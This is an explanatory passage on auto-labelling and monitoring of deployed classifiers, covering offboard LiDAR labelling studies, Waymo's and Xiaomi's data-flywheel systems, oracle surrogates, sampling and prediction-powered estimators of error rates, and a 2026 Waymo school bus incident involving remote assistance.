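Later frames added 4.7 percentage points for parked vehicles but only 1.4 for moving ones. A likely reason is that the LiDAR often gets one good view of a parked car as it passes the car, and that view determines the box for the whole recording. A system limited to earlier frames doesn't have that view until the LiDAR has passed. When the system started from the best-scoring box in the entire recording but used the LiDAR points of only one frame at a time, its accuracy was 78.1%, slightly better than with all the earlier frames, so access to the best view mattered more than having more points.

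Later frames mainly correct the size and position of boxes. The steps after detection refine only objects that the detector has already found, so they cannot add a person it missed in every frame. At one busy intersection, the system missed sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects, and drew boxes around car-shaped objects that were not cars. Qi and colleagues suggest that adding camera images could solve such cases.

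### How closely people agree on a box

People draw the reference boxes in these tests, so the scores mean little unless we know how consistent people are. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical boxes score 100%, and boxes that don't overlap score 0%. The measure is strict. If a labeller draws a car's box 7% too long, wide and high, the IoU is about 82%. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is a width error of 13 centimetres.

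Qi and colleagues chose five recordings at random, about 100 seconds of driving, and had experienced labellers relabel each one three times. Twelve people shared the 15 tasks and produced about 2,300 labels, each covering one object for as long as it was visible. Their vehicle boxes overlapped the public reference boxes by an average of 80.9% in 3D and 88.0% when seen from above, which ignores height. The 3D overlap fell with distance, from 85.8% within 30 metres to 72.6% beyond 50 metres, where an object may reflect only a few laser pulses.

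The 80.9% figure comes from comparing each new label with the published reference, not with other labellers' labels. It excludes every box with almost no match in the reference, so it covers only how people draw a box once they have found the object, not whether they agree that the object is there.

The system's boxes overlapped the reference by 80.3%. Beyond 50 metres their overlap was 76.3%, which appears better than people's, but the system had fewer matched boxes at that range (5,338 compared with 6,135), and the missing ones were probably harder. Qi and colleagues warn that the system's overlaps and people's are not directly comparable.

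They therefore also measured average precision (AP), which accounts for missed objects and false boxes as well as placement. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a reference box exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, people scored 86.5 for vehicles and the system scored 85.4. At 80%, the scores were 60.5 and 56.9. The low human score at the stricter threshold suggests that much of the apparent error there comes from uncertainty in the reference boxes.

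*DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) improves on this system and compares its results with the same human labels. It runs its tracker forwards and backwards through the recording and keeps a lost object's track open until the end, so it can reconnect an object that disappears for a while. It then corrects each object's size, position and confidence separately. On the same five recordings, it scored 90.2 at the 70% threshold and 67.6 at the 80% threshold, 3.8 and 7.1 points above the human labels.

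Ma and colleagues call this the first offboard detector to outperform average human labels, but the comparison covers only vehicles in 100 seconds of driving. AP also requires a confidence score for every box. The human labelers had not given any, so the number of LiDAR points in each box was used instead. A different substitute would have changed the human score.

Another problem is that the reference labels were also made by people. DetZero trained on about 800 recordings from the same dataset, so it could learn that dataset's labelling conventions, such as how tightly to draw a box around a half-hidden car. Some of its advantage may come from matching those conventions rather than from locating the cars more accurately. The two teams also describe the human task differently. Ma and colleagues write that people relabelled single frames while the reference labels were based on several, which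 would have put the relabellers at a disadvantage. Qi and colleagues write that the labellers followed the dataset's own protocol and gave one label per object track.

### Training on the automatic labels

Both teams tested whether a detector could learn from automatic labels in place of human ones. They trained their labelling systems on 79 human-labelled recordings, about 10% of the training set, and used the systems to label the other 719. They then trained a single-frame detector, of a kind that could run in a car, on various mixtures of human and automatic labels.

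Qi and colleagues' detector had an AP for vehicles of 64.3 with only 10% of the human labels and 71.2 with all of them. With 10% human and 90% automatic labels, its AP was 70.0, so the automatic labels recovered most of the difference. DetZero had similar results for vehicles, with an AP of 66.9 using 10% of the human labels, 75.4 using all of them and 74.4 using the mixture.

A second test by Qi and colleagues is closer to the problem of a deployed car because it involves distribution shift. They ran a detector trained on the main dataset on recordings from Kirkland, Washington, where the weather was mostly rainy. It scored 59.4. Retraining it on 680 new recordings labelled with its own output raised the score only to 60.3, while using labels from the offboard system raised it to 64.2. The offboard system is a larger model and also uses more frames, so the extra frames may not account for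 the whole difference.

For pedestrians, DetZero's mixture did better than human labels alone (78.9 versus 77.5). Ma and colleagues found that the automatic set contained fewer pedestrians, especially hard, distant ones. They conclude that a detector trained on it produces fewer false boxes.

By their counts, human labellers had marked 0.30 million pedestrian boxes with fewer than five LiDAR points, and automatic boxes closely matched only 0.16 million of these (53%). The share was 84% for pedestrians with five or more points and lowest, at 34%, for vehicles with fewer than five. Some automatic boxes may have been badly placed rather than absent, so the unmatched shares overstate how many labels were missing.

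During training, a detector normally treats every unlabelled place as empty, so each unlabelled pedestrian becomes an example of a person to ignore. If the onboard detector and the offboard system both miss a distant pedestrian, retraining will reinforce the onboard detector's mistake. AP can still rise because the detector draws fewer false boxes elsewhere. For a fast-moving car, worse detection of distant pedestrians could matter more than the gain in AP.

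Much of the loss seems to occur early in the process. Before any filtering, DetZero's detector boxes overlapped 97.1% of pedestrians by at least 30%, but only 7.3% of its pedestrian boxes were correct. Filtering and tracking raised the correct share to 40.3% and lowered coverage to 91.3%. An engineer who wants labels for rare field errors might prefer to keep more doubtful boxes and have people check them.

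Later frames can also produce labels that are correct but impossible to learn from. A child may be completely hidden behind a van in one frame and step out a second later. A label marking the child in the first frame would be correct, but that frame gave the onboard detector no evidence of the child. Training on many such labels would teach the detector to guess. Later frames are most useful where the original frame contained some evidence and the onboard detector misclassified it.

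### What companies state and what they have measured

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues explain in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the industry uses the term "data flywheel" for the cycle of finding errors, relabelling them and retraining. Several car companies describe such a cycle, but it is much harder to find out how often their automatic labels are wrong.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's version, a cycle that begins when a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and uses it to train the Driver, the model that drives the car. It tests the changed Driver in a simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. If the Driver then passes the company's safety review, Waymo deploys it.

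In the terms used earlier, the Critic returns a verdict on driving rather than a label for an object. The corrected behaviour serves as the label, though it doesn't identify what the car misclassified, if anything. A separate company post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, adds that riders and communities also report problems, and that automatic labellers categorise the data before retraining. (Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff about a scene during a trip, but that is a human oracle.)

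The Critic examines millions of road miles a week, according to Waymo, far more than people could watch. Neither post gives an error rate for the Critic or the automatic labellers. Qi and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, published measurements of a 2021 research system on a public dataset. Waymo's posts don't link the current labellers to that system, so its scores can't be assumed to apply to them.

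Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." The Critic only partly removes this danger, because the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model represents two different scenes in nearly the same way, the Driver may confuse them, the Critic may miss the error, and the Simulator may not produce a test that reveals it. The Critic also confirms that the errors it finds have been repaired, so a single blind spot would affect both steps.

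Waymo has some protection against this. Separate software in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and rider complaints don't depend on the Foundation Model. Without figures, it is hard to judge how much protection these add.

*DriveFoundry* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, that labels the reasons for a driving decision as well as the objects in a scene. Rules first propose what the car was doing and why, based on its path, the lane layout and the traffic signals. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then refines the proposal. People review the result, and their corrections train the next version of the labelling model. As that model improves, people concentrate on low-confidence samples, unusual scenes and cases where models disagree.

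*DriveFoundry* keeps later observations apart from the evidence available at the moment of decision, so a label for a decision can't rely on hindsight. It leaves a judgement out of training if the judgement is uncertain or the recording doesn't contain enough evidence for it. It also records where each label came from, which makes it possible to find and replace a bad batch. It retrains the driving model on the new corrections and a sample of old records, a simple protection against the forgetting that elastic weight consolidation was meant to prevent.

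The experiments test the driving model rather than the labels. In one, people who didn't know which model they were judging accepted 84.2% of its explanations for 298 critical scenes, compared with 78.5% for an Nvidia model. On 1,000 human-labeled frames, the driving model's accuracy was 75.2% for identifying the key factors in the scene, 81.5% for speed decisions such as yielding, and 72.1% for lateral decisions such as changing lanes.

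Another experiment used 200 clips in which roadwork either blocked the lane or only appeared to, the kind of distinction Waymo's cars had to make in Phoenix. The model passed 84.5% of the clips when it worked out the cause of an obstruction before choosing an action, and 60.5% without that step. Both versions had trained on 20,000 new samples, so the comparison supports the reasoning step but doesn't measure how much the new samples helped.

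Human review is the main safeguard in Xiaomi's process, but people do not always review a machine's proposals well. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labelling for automated driving for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One expert described annotators who "over-trusted tool outputs" and let automatic labels through. Others said that annotators repeated mistakes because they lacked feedback, and that there were too few reviewers for the volume of data.

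The study is qualitative, so it lists 18 kinds of error but doesn't measure how often each occurs. Saeeda and colleagues also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer across the interviews, so an error that few people had noticed would not be on the list. Such an error might be the kind that automatic labelling makes hardest to notice.

### Errors that stay hidden

An automatic oracle can detect a classifier's error only when the two disagree. If both give the same wrong answer, the error goes undetected. How often this happens depends on whether they tend to fail on the same inputs, which is hard to infer from the oracle's overall accuracy.

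Suppose a two-class classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and an oracle is wrong on 2%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1% of inputs, so the oracle misses one in 50 of the classifier's errors. If the oracle is wrong only on inputs where the classifier is wrong too, it misses two in five. The oracle is equally accurate in both cases, but it misses 20 times as many of the classifier's errors in the second.

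Checking only the disagreements makes matters worse because it misses the errors that the system and the oracle share. With independent errors, the two disagree on 6.8% of inputs, and the oracle is right in 72% of those cases. With fully overlapping errors, they disagree on 3%, and the oracle is right every time. An engineer who sends only disagreements to human reviewers would conclude that the second oracle is perfect. Xiaomi's practice of reviewing cases where models disagree uses people's time well, but it has this weakness unless people also review some cases where the models agree. *DriveFoundry* does include some inspection of sampled automatic labels.

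What stays hidden depends on what the oracle and the classifier share.

Later frames from the same sensor help correct errors caused by distance or a temporary obstruction, but not errors caused by information the sensor never records. The systems of Qi and Ma use only LiDAR, which measures shape, so more frames would not let them read a ramp closure sign or tell a red light from a green one. Neither the oracle nor the car can detect an object that stays hidden for the whole recording.

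A second sensor avoids some of these failures, but it must be aligned with the first. If the LiDAR and the camera are slightly misaligned in direction or time, labels from one will land in the wrong place on the other. One expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed had projected LiDAR labels onto camera images and found that they sometimes missed the object. Such errors are systematic. A slight rotation between the sensors shifts all the labels the same way, and the classifier can learn the shift.

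Qi and colleagues trained their offboard system and their onboard detector on human labels from the same dataset. If those labels leave out people on scooters, both models can learn to leave them out, however many frames the offboard system receives. Another expert described a list of categories, drawn up in the United States, that didn't include trams. A model trained on that list can't return "tram", and a test set based on the same list can't reveal the gap.

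Waymo's Driver and Critic share an underlying model, as do the parts of Xiaomi's system that predict what will happen next and judge a planned action. Xiaomi's paper, *DriveFoundry*, notes that this sharing may correlate the two parts' errors. In one of the paper's tests, one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote questions about how a scene would change if one fact were different, people corrected them, and the same Qwen model graded the answers. The driving model, which was built on an earlier Qwen model, scored 61.1 out of 100. The human corrections make the reference answers more reliable, but a grader from the same family may still accept a mistake that it would make itself.

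None of the driving studies above measured how often the oracle and the onboard classifier were wrong on the same inputs. Qi and Ma had human labels, an offboard system and an onboard detector for the same recordings, so they could have counted the objects that people marked and both systems missed. The best available evidence of such shared errors is DetZero's shortage of labels for objects with few LiDAR points, because an onboard detector working from a single frame is likely to have trouble with the same objects.

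Operators of a deployed system can estimate this overlap by having people label a random sample of inputs, including ones on which the oracle and the classifier agree. Automatic judges for image classifiers need the same kind of check. Random sampling requires many labels when shared errors are rare. If both are wrong on one input in 1,000, people would have to label about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. Sampling more heavily where shared errors are likely, such as distant objects, heavy rain and categories that were rare in training, requires fewer labels but finds only the failures that someone thought to look for.

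## Measuring a deployed classifier with an automatic judge and sampled human labels

Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II have developed a way to measure how often an image classifier is wrong after its release. An automatic judge checks every output, and people label a sample of the images when the judge's figures suggest a problem. *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* (Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes the judge, called ICOS (Image Classification Oracle Surrogate). An oracle surrogate is a program that marks each output as right or wrong without having the correct label. It doesn't have to be right about every image to estimate accuracy, because its false alarms and missed errors can cancel out. Retraining requires more accurate verdicts, since a mistake can put a wrong label into the training data or keep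 a real error out of it.

### Where the judge's rules come from

ICOS takes an image and the class that a network gave it, and checks the pair against rules that a correct output should satisfy. The rules have three sources:

- Experts write rules about the place where the classifier works. If a camera points at a garden, the answer "airplane" must be wrong. For handwritten digits, the researchers imagined a system with separate entry forms for digits without straight lines (0, 3, 6, 8, 9), digits with only straight lines (1, 4, 7) and the rest (2, 5). An output of 7 for an image from the first form breaks a rule.
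- A decision-tree algorithm finds rules in the training images. One of them sets limits for ten pixels and treats any answer other than 1 as wrong if an image falls within all ten. The researchers kept only rules with at least 99% confidence that also covered enough images.
- A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, learns what the network's final probabilities look like when its answer is correct. It learns this from labelled images that the network did not train on.

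ICOS checks the rules in this order and returns "fail" at the first violation. Each extra rule can therefore catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

The expert rules use evidence that the network lacks, because the network receives only the image and not the form it came from. If the experts are right, the rules also raise no false alarms. However, if the system knows which form a digit came from, engineers could make the classifier choose the most probable digit among those the rules allow. This would prevent some errors, but the rules would then never fire, so the judge would lose its most independent source of evidence.

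### How often ICOS is right

Guerriero and colleagues tested ICOS on 12 networks, three for each of four image collections, and repeated each test 30 times. They compared it with two other judges. SelfChecker flags an output when a network's internal layers are inconsistent with its final answer, and the other judge takes a majority vote among the three networks for the same collection. In the table, the first figure is the share of errors the judge caught and the second is the share of correct outputs it flagged, both averaged over three networks.

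| Images | ICOS | SelfChecker | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 77% / 0.8% | 79% / 5.1% | 42% / 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% / 25% | 81% / 29% | 40% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet, ten categories | 81% / 40% | 83% / 35% | 36% / 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% / 25% | 88% / 25% | 35% / 2.7% |

The majority vote missed more than half of the errors because the three networks had learned from the same data and made correlated errors. When it did flag an output, it was more likely to be right.

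On the digits, the networks made about 790 errors per 20,000 images. At the rates in the table, ICOS would flag about 610 of those errors and 150 correct outputs. The estimated accuracy would be 96.2%, almost the same as the true 96.1%, because the 150 false flags nearly offset the 180 missed errors. On ImageNet, false flags would outnumber missed errors. ICOS would flag nearly 1,200 of 2,000 images when only 960 were errors, so an accuracy of 52% would appear to be about 40%.

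Most of the success on digits came from the imaginary entry forms. Without the expert rules, ICOS caught only 13% of the digit errors, compared with 58% to 72% on the other collections. The networks for those collections were much weaker, with pre-deployment test accuracies of 52% to 70%, and weak networks probably make more errors that are easy to spot. Classifiers that companies deploy will usually have error rates closer to those of the digit networks, where the learned rules did worst.

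Engineers can make the judge catch more errors by keeping learned rules that cover few images or are less reliable. When the researchers kept all of these rules, the share of errors caught rose by about 26% on average, but the false-alarm rate for the digits rose almost fifteenfold, to roughly 12%. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber all the network's errors by about three to one.

### What happens when conditions change

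The learned rules describe the data that engineers had before release, so they become less reliable as data in the field diverges from it. To test this, Guerriero and colleagues swapped the labels of two digits in the training set and left the test images unchanged. They call this label shift, but in the terms used earlier it is concept drift.

The outcome depended on which digits were swapped. The expert rules caught the errors from swapping 2 and 7, because those digits belong to different forms. A coarser set of rules, which only separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, missed the errors from swapping 5 and 6. ICOS and SelfChecker both did badly when 6 and 8 were swapped, which belong to the same group in both sets of rules.

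An expert rule can thus detect a confusion only between categories that someone separated in advance. If the classifier mistakes a new kind of vehicle for an older kind, a rule that separates vehicles from animals will not catch the error.

### A cheap check that triggers an expensive one

Because an automatic judge can fail unnoticed, the Naples group combined it with human labels. The combination first appeared in Guerriero's doctoral thesis, which found that assessment with human labels cost more but gave estimates closer to the true accuracy. The 2023 paper on iterative assessment tests a version called DAIC (DNN Assessment and Improvement Cycle).

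In each cycle, the predicted accuracy is the share of outputs that pass a judge similar to ICOS. If it is more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release, or below 80%, people label a sample of the images. Engineers use these labels to get a better estimate of accuracy and to retrain the network.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the cycle on a digit classifier that began with 1,000 training images and received 1,000 new ones in each cycle. From the fourth cycle on, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the new data.

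| Cycle | Actual accuracy | Judge's estimate | Estimate from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 82.5% | not triggered |
| 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 88.8% | 85.0% | not triggered |
| 8 | 89.4% | 85.1% | not triggered |

Whether the cycle worked depended on the choice of judge. With SelfChecker as the judge, the estimate in the fourth cycle was 86.8%, so nobody labelled anything and accuracy stayed near 70% for the rest of the experiment.

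The test favoured the judge with expert rules, because 2 and 7 came from different forms. If the researchers had swapped 6 and 8, that judge would probably have missed the drop too. The trigger also nearly went off by mistake in the third cycle, when the judge's estimate was only 1.4 points above the threshold for calling in people, although accuracy had not changed. A sensible precaution would be to have people label a small random sample in every cycle, whatever the judge's estimate.

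In this experiment, humans labeled 500 images in each of three cycles, half of all the images that arrived. Accuracy recovered fully only in the seventh cycle, when the network trained on those 1,500 new images alone. The older images were still labeled with the old meanings of 2 and 7, which had probably kept accuracy from recovering sooner. If only the appearance of the images had changed, as it does in fog, the old labels would still be correct, and discarding them would risk the forgetting described earlier.

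Engineers also have to refit the judge's automatic rules whenever they change the training data, so any repeated mistake in the new human labels will affect the judge too.

### Choosing which images people label

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000,000 images and gets 2% of them wrong. A monitor catches 70% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct outputs. It flags 63,000 images, of which 14,000 were misclassified and 49,000 were classified correctly, and it misses 6,000 errors.

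The simplest way to measure the error rate is to have people label a random sample. If the true rate is θ and the sample contains n images, the variance of the measured rate is about θ(1 − θ)/n. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 15,670 images would contain about 313 misclassified images, and the engineers could estimate the rate to within about 0.22 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of labels available is often much smaller. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares selection methods on language models for code, allows 200 labels. A random sample of that size would contain about four misclassified inputs at the same error rate, and the margin would be about two percentage points either way.

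Random sampling spends nearly all of its labels on correct outputs, which are of little use for retraining. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, therefore look for errors deliberately and correct the estimate afterwards. The correction requires that every image has a known, non-zero probability of selection. The standard formula for repeated draws, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, is

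θ̂ = (1/nN) Σ zᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the number of images, n is the number of draws, πᵢ is the probability of picking image i on any one draw, and zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got it wrong and 0 otherwise. To see why this is unbiased, take a single draw. Image i contributes zᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, so its expected contribution is zᵢ. Adding these up over all the images gives the true number of errors, and dividing by N gives the true rate. The selection probabilities cancel out, even if they were a poor guide to where the errors are.

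Inverse-probability weighting works in the same way if each image has its own independent chance of being labelled. In the example, the engineers could label each flagged image with a probability of 10% and each unflagged image with a probability of 1%. This again takes about 15,670 labels. They would expect 1,400 errors from the first group, each of which counts as ten, and 60 from the second, each of which counts as 100:

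1,400 × 10 + 60 × 100 = 20,000 errors

The sample contains more than four times as many errors as the random one, and the margin shrinks to about 0.17 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged images. If that part of the sample happened to contain 70 errors instead of 60, the estimate would rise by 1,000.

The method in the 2021 paper, DeepEST, adjusts the probabilities as it goes. It picks the first image at random. At each later step it usually follows weights that lead from images already chosen to others that look likely to be errors, because the network's confidence is low or because they are far from the training data. The rest of the time it picks at random. The probability of choosing image i at step k is

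q = r · (weights leading to i) / (weights leading to all images not yet chosen) + (1 − r) / (number of images left)

with r set to 0.8. The random part keeps every remaining image's chance above zero, and it also helps the search to leave an area that contains no errors. In tests with five combinations of network and dataset, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

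*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods, five of them new, and found that the new ones did better in almost all settings. The group has since worked with researchers at Delft to apply this kind of sampling to language models in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (2025).

### When only flagged images get labels

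Many teams send only the flagged images to human reviewers. In the example, reviewers would find that 22% of these were errors, far above the true rate of 2%. Dividing the 14,000 errors found by all 1,000,000 images gives 1.4%, which is too low. Weighting can't correct either figure, because the unflagged images had no chance of being selected and the formula would divide by zero.

Selective labelling also distorts training. The labelled set contains 11 times the normal share of errors and an unusual number of difficult images, so a network trained on it alone will adapt to an unrepresentative mix of images. The 6,000 missed errors never enter the training data. If retraining fixed every kind of error that the monitor can flag, reviewers would find no errors and the team might conclude that the classifier was perfect, even though it still misclassified 6,000 images that the next round of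 labelling would also skip.

One could try to estimate the missing weights afterwards by comparing the labelled images with the rest. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, using 1,620 recordings of 15 kinds of place. They selected recordings for labelling in several ways and weighted each labelled recording by its estimated density among all the recordings divided by its density among the labelled ones, so a recording of a common but under-labelled kind would count for more.

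The weights helped when the selection method favoured variety. With 300 labels or fewer, one way of estimating the weights brought the measured accuracy close to the true figure. When the method selected the recordings on which the classifier was least certain, none of the three ways of estimating weights corrected the bias. This is probably because the sample lacked recordings with confident answers, and reweighting the uncertain ones cannot make up for that. A team that reviews only low-confidence outputs has the same gap in its sample.

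Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues also regard random sampling as unreliable and impractical, because results vary widely between samples and many of the recordings add little information. The objection is fair when there are only 50 labels. But a team can calculate this variation from the sample itself and reduce it with more labels, whereas calculating the bias of a selected sample requires labelling some of what the selection left out.

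### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines verdicts on all the images with human labels for a random few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For an error rate, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average verdict on the unlabelled images) − (average of verdict minus truth on the labelled images)

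where a verdict of "error" counts as 1 and a verdict of "correct" as 0. The second average, which they call the rectifier, measures how much the judge overstates the error rate. In the example, the monitor flags 6.3% of all images. In a random sample of 2,000, it would flag about 126 and people would find about 40 errors, so it overstates the rate by 4.3 points. Subtracting 4.3 from 6.3 gives the true rate of 2%.

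The method requires no assumptions about the judge's quality. Even if the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes, the estimate stays unbiased, because the human labels reveal those mistakes in the sample. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the formula to survey sampling, where statisticians have long used it to adjust survey estimates using cheaper information.

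The loss of precision can be serious. In the example, the verdict exceeds the truth by 1 on the 4.9% of images that are false alarms and falls short by 1 on the 0.6% that are missed errors. The variance of this difference is 0.053, while the variance of the true outcome is 0.020. With 2,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.31 if the team ignored the monitor, because the many false alarms add more noise than the monitor's information removes.

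A later version solves this by multiplying every verdict by a factor λ. The best value here is about 0.22, so the formula counts each flag as roughly a fifth of an error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that with this adjustment, and with many more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the automatic and human scores. The paper derives this for comparisons of translation systems, but the algebra is the same for an error rate. In the example the squared correlation is 0.14, so a monitor that catches 70% of errors saves only 14% of the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms the limiting case, in which uninformative predictions save no labels.

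Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used the method to monitor a classifier over time as they gradually added noise to its images. At each step, their monitor received one image with a human label and 15 without. A much larger network, trained on the same data as the classifier, supplied provisional labels for those 15. The average error rate passed the permitted level at about step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the human labels. A monitor that used no human labels never raised the alarm.

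This saves 5% of the labels, or a fifth of the delay after the limit was passed. A better judge helps more. In a second experiment, on a language model that answered questions, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and step 450 with the strongest, compared with about step 530 with human labels alone. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices. Its method chooses which judges to run on each item and requests more human labels where those judges leave more uncertainty, within a single budget.

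Another correction uses the judge's known error rates. If it catches a share s of errors and flags a share a of correct outputs, then

θ = (flag rate − a) / (s − a)

which in the example is (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.02. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a correction of this kind can be more precise than human labels alone, depending on how accurate the judge is. In the field, its weakness is that s and a can change. If rain raised the false-alarm rate to 6%, the monitor would flag 7.3% of images, and the formula with the old rates would return an error rate of 3.5% although the classifier had not got any worse. Prediction-powered inference avoids this if the human labels come from the same period as the verdicts.

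### What each error costs and how many corrections are wrong

At $0.10 a label, reviewing all 63,000 flagged images costs $6,300, or $0.45 for each of the 14,000 errors found. The other 6,000 errors are spread among 937,000 unflagged images, so finding them by random search would cost about $15.60 each. A team may need to label some unflagged images for measurement, but it would seldom want to search them for training examples.

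Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, turn this reasoning into a rule for when to stop. If a label costs c and finding an error is worth v, labelling is worthwhile as long as the chance that the network misclassified the next image exceeds c/v. Their program starts with the images on which the network is least certain, estimates that chance from the error rate among the last 20 labels, and stops when the estimate falls below c/v. With v at 20 times c, it labelled 23.5% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found 79% of the errors.

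The rule stopped too early by its own standard. Continuing until 50 labels in a row revealed no error required labeling 32.9% of the images, but it found 90% of the errors and gave a higher net value. The rule stopped early because it used only the last 20 labels. The error rate among 20 labels is always a multiple of 5%, so "below 5%" means no errors. If one image in ten is still an error, 20 labels in a row will contain none about 12% of the time.

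These calculations treat the reviewers as perfect. Suppose instead that they err on 3% of images, and that when they err on an image the classifier got wrong, they confirm its answer. They then correct 13,580 of the 14,000 flagged errors and miss the other 420. They also wrongly change 1,470 of the 49,000 outputs that were right. About 10% of their 15,050 proposed corrections are therefore wrong, even though they judge 97% of images correctly, because most of the images they see need no correction.

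Lowering the monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with everything else unchanged, has a large effect:

| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 63,000 | 23,800 |
| Errors among them | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Cost per error | $0.45 | $0.17 |
| Wrong corrections | 1,470 of 15,050 (9.8%) | 294 of 13,874 (2.1%) |
| Labels saved in measuring the error rate | 14% | 40% |

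The monitor misses 6,000 errors in both cases, but the corrections become much more accurate without the reviewers improving. This suggests that a team with noisy labels should examine its monitor's false alarms as well as its labelling instructions.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the measured error rate even more in a random sample, where the classifier is right on 98% of the images. The reviewers would report 97% of the real errors and also 3% of the correct outputs as errors, so the measured error rate would be 4.9% instead of 2%. Inverse-probability weighting and prediction-powered inference don't prevent this, because both treat the human label as correct. The remedy takes fairly little work, since only the reported errors need a second review. In a sample of 2,000 that would be about 98 images, and if the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, the measured rate would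 fall to just under 2%.

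## A robotaxi that asks a person: the Austin school bus incident

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, sent a question about it to a remote worker, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not regulate, is examining the event. A person advising a driverless car in traffic has seconds to answer, and the car may act on the answer before anyone checks it, whereas a reviewer labelling a sample of images can take time over each one and have a colleague check the label the next day.

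### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, the bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right westbound lane to pick up students. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. East Oltorf Street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. Video shows what followed:

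1. The Waymo car, which was empty and heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The stationary Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

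The incident did not cause a crash. In the cases described so far, a wrong label caused harm later, through retraining or a distorted error rate. Here the robotaxi had acted correctly because its classifier was uncertain, and the human oracle's wrong answer led it to commit a violation within moments.

The NTSB has not explained what the agent saw or why they answered "No". It is also unclear what triggered the car's question. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the passing traffic as the cause, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Reuters is right, other drivers' violations made the software less certain of a correct decision.

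The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would be in 2027 or early 2028.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car starts each exchange with a human agent by requesting specific information, and that its software can use or reject the agent's advice. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A separate Event Response Team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions and emergency services.

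The request for help works like a runtime monitor's flag, and a car that is wrong about a bus but highly confident never sends one. A false alarm, though, causes only a short wait and takes up a little of an agent's time, at least while the car is standing still.

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

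Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help, but its other figures imply an upper limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 rides a week. Each ride can therefore receive at most 106 seconds of an agent's time on average, even if agents never take a break or wait for a request. If a typical request took 15 seconds, agents could handle no more than about seven per ride. This limit shows only that agents cannot be supervising most of each trip, and the true number of requests may be far smaller.

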